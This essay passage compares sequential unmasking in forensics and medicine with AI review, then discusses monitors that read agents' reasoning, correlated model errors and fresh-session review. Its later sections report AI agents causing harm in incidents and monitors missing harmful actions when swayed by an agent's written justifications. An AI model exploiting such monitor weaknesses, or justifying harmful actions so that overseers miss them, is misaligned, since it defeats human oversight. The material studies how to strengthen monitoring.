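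There is no settled practice on whether second readers should see the first opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that European guidelines make no recommendation, and that British systems let second readers reveal the first opinion if they wish.

### Evidence first, context later

Withholding a first opinion or a patient's history may deprive the second reader of information they need. Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, delays such information without discarding it. The examiner studies the evidence itself before learning anything that suggests what it ought to show.

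Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, explains the procedure and links the FBI's use of a similar approach to a famous mistake. In 2004 the bureau wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and official investigators found that circular reasoning had played a part. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene, then treat those features as proof of a match. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner would:

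1. study the print from the scene alone and record its features;
2. look at the suspect's print only after that;
3. compare the two.

An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should receive only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. For example, a pathologist would examine the body first, and a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing.

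The order matters because people use what they already believe to interpret ambiguous evidence, as Norman's radiologists did. Recording the ambiguous evidence before reading the history prevents the history from counting twice, once on its own and again through its effect on how the evidence is read. Delaying the first suggestion may be especially important in medicine, since LeBlanc found that suggesting a second diagnosis later did not make people reinterpret the signs.

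There is good evidence that context sways forensic experts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes fingerprint examiners who tended to abandon their own earlier matches after hearing about a mistaken match in a previous evaluation. These findings are a good reason to control what examiners know, but they do not show whether sequential unmasking reduces errors.

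Doctors can also record a diagnosis before seeing information that might sway them. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a 2009 study, pathologists diagnosed 99 skin growths from slides alone and later with clinical information about the patient. The number of growths on which they all agreed rose from 36 to 51. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the clinical details helped them reach the right answer or swayed them all in the same direction, but the earlier diagnoses at least show which opinions changed.

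### When the other opinion comes from a machine

A doctor who sees an AI system's suggestion before forming a diagnosis is in much the same position as a second mammogram reader who can see the first reader's decision. Zöller and colleagues list three things known to influence whether people take such advice: when they receive it, automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine) and algorithmic aversion (the tendency to distrust one).

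In one study, researchers gave 2,133 cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the models' answers with diagnoses from physicians who had not seen those answers. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Adding one physician therefore improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. A doctor who followed the model instead of diagnosing independently would give up that improvement.

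A model's wrong answer was much more likely to match another model's than a physician's. All five models are now badly out of date, and a current model would leave fewer mistakes for a physician to catch. But the physician can catch those mistakes only by reaching a conclusion independently.

A hospital could protect that independence by recording the doctor's diagnosis before revealing the machine's. Zöller and colleagues also suggest asking for another human opinion only when the doctor is unsure or disagrees with the models. As with the three readers above, the extra effort then goes to the cases most likely to need it.

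### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Developers can use one AI model to check an agent's transcript for harmful actions. If the transcript includes the agent's written reasoning, the first model reads the agent's justification along with its actions.

When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about half when it could not. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not stated the harm it caused.

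*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a model used to analyse transcripts from a separate incident. The model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noticed this during their work and did not test it in a controlled comparison, but it fits Anthropic's result.

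Sequential unmasking suggests that a monitor could first judge only the agent's actions, record its verdict, and then read the reasoning for admissions or plans that the actions do not reveal. After reading the reasoning, the monitor could add a warning but not cancel one without further checks. Anthropic does not report testing this order. A fair test would also include harmless runs, because a monitor that cannot see why an agent did something may raise more false alarms.

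### Why copies of a model are not independent

Two copies of a model have the same training and internal settings, so if they also receive the same context, their answers can differ only because they choose each word with some randomness. Mehta and Datta's agent, for example, gave the same wrong answer in most of its runs on some questions, and a majority vote among the runs would have picked that answer.

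In 75% of replays, Anthropic's internal research model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. If each replay independently had a 75% chance of this mistake, the majority answer from three replays would be wrong 84% of the time. Taking a majority doesn't help when the model, given its context, is more likely to be wrong than right.

Different models can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine AI judges that classified 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent judges with the same accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one. The paper estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth using a formula that can be written as

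effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. A hundred would be worth about 2.5 votes, and no number could exceed 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so more than 99% of the time, despite having no publicly stated direct link. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so mixing models may become less useful as models improve.

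### A fresh session or a different model?

A copy of the same model can still be a useful reviewer if it sees something different from what the agent saw. For instance, separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs of the real internet that the agent had dismissed. The simplest way to arrange this is to open a new session and give the reviewer only the finished work.

A second reader who has not seen the first conclusion may help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites work by Tsui in which models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's. A fresh session can make a model's own work look like someone else's.

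To test this, Song took 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The original request and the work, in a fresh session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
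| The full original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The full original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines both columns, a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not clearly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). Song had earlier reported that second advantage, but withdrew the claim after finding that it came from the first of three runs. The correction also left out one run because Song could not confirm that its records were the model's unedited output. With that run included, the advantage would still have been statistically significant, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether that run is counted.

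Song (2026) later gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*When Does a Second Model Help?*). One fresh-session review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The difference was statistically significant.

This result may reflect GPT-5.4's greater ability to find these errors rather than a benefit of mixing models. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did no better than the original model, so a weak reviewer is not worth adding just because it is different. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need models of equal reviewing ability, each reviewing both its own work and the others'.

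Neither experiment tested the kind of mistake behind the 2026 security incidents. The errors in Song's experiment were in the work itself, where any careful reader could find them, but Anthropic's false statement about internet access was in the instructions. A reviewer that received those instructions could make the same mistake as the agent, even if it came from another company and had never seen the agent's reasoning. Withholding all the instructions would also hide what the agent had permission to do, which the reviewer needs to know. The reviewer could instead receive the permissions as rules and check any claim about the environment against the results.
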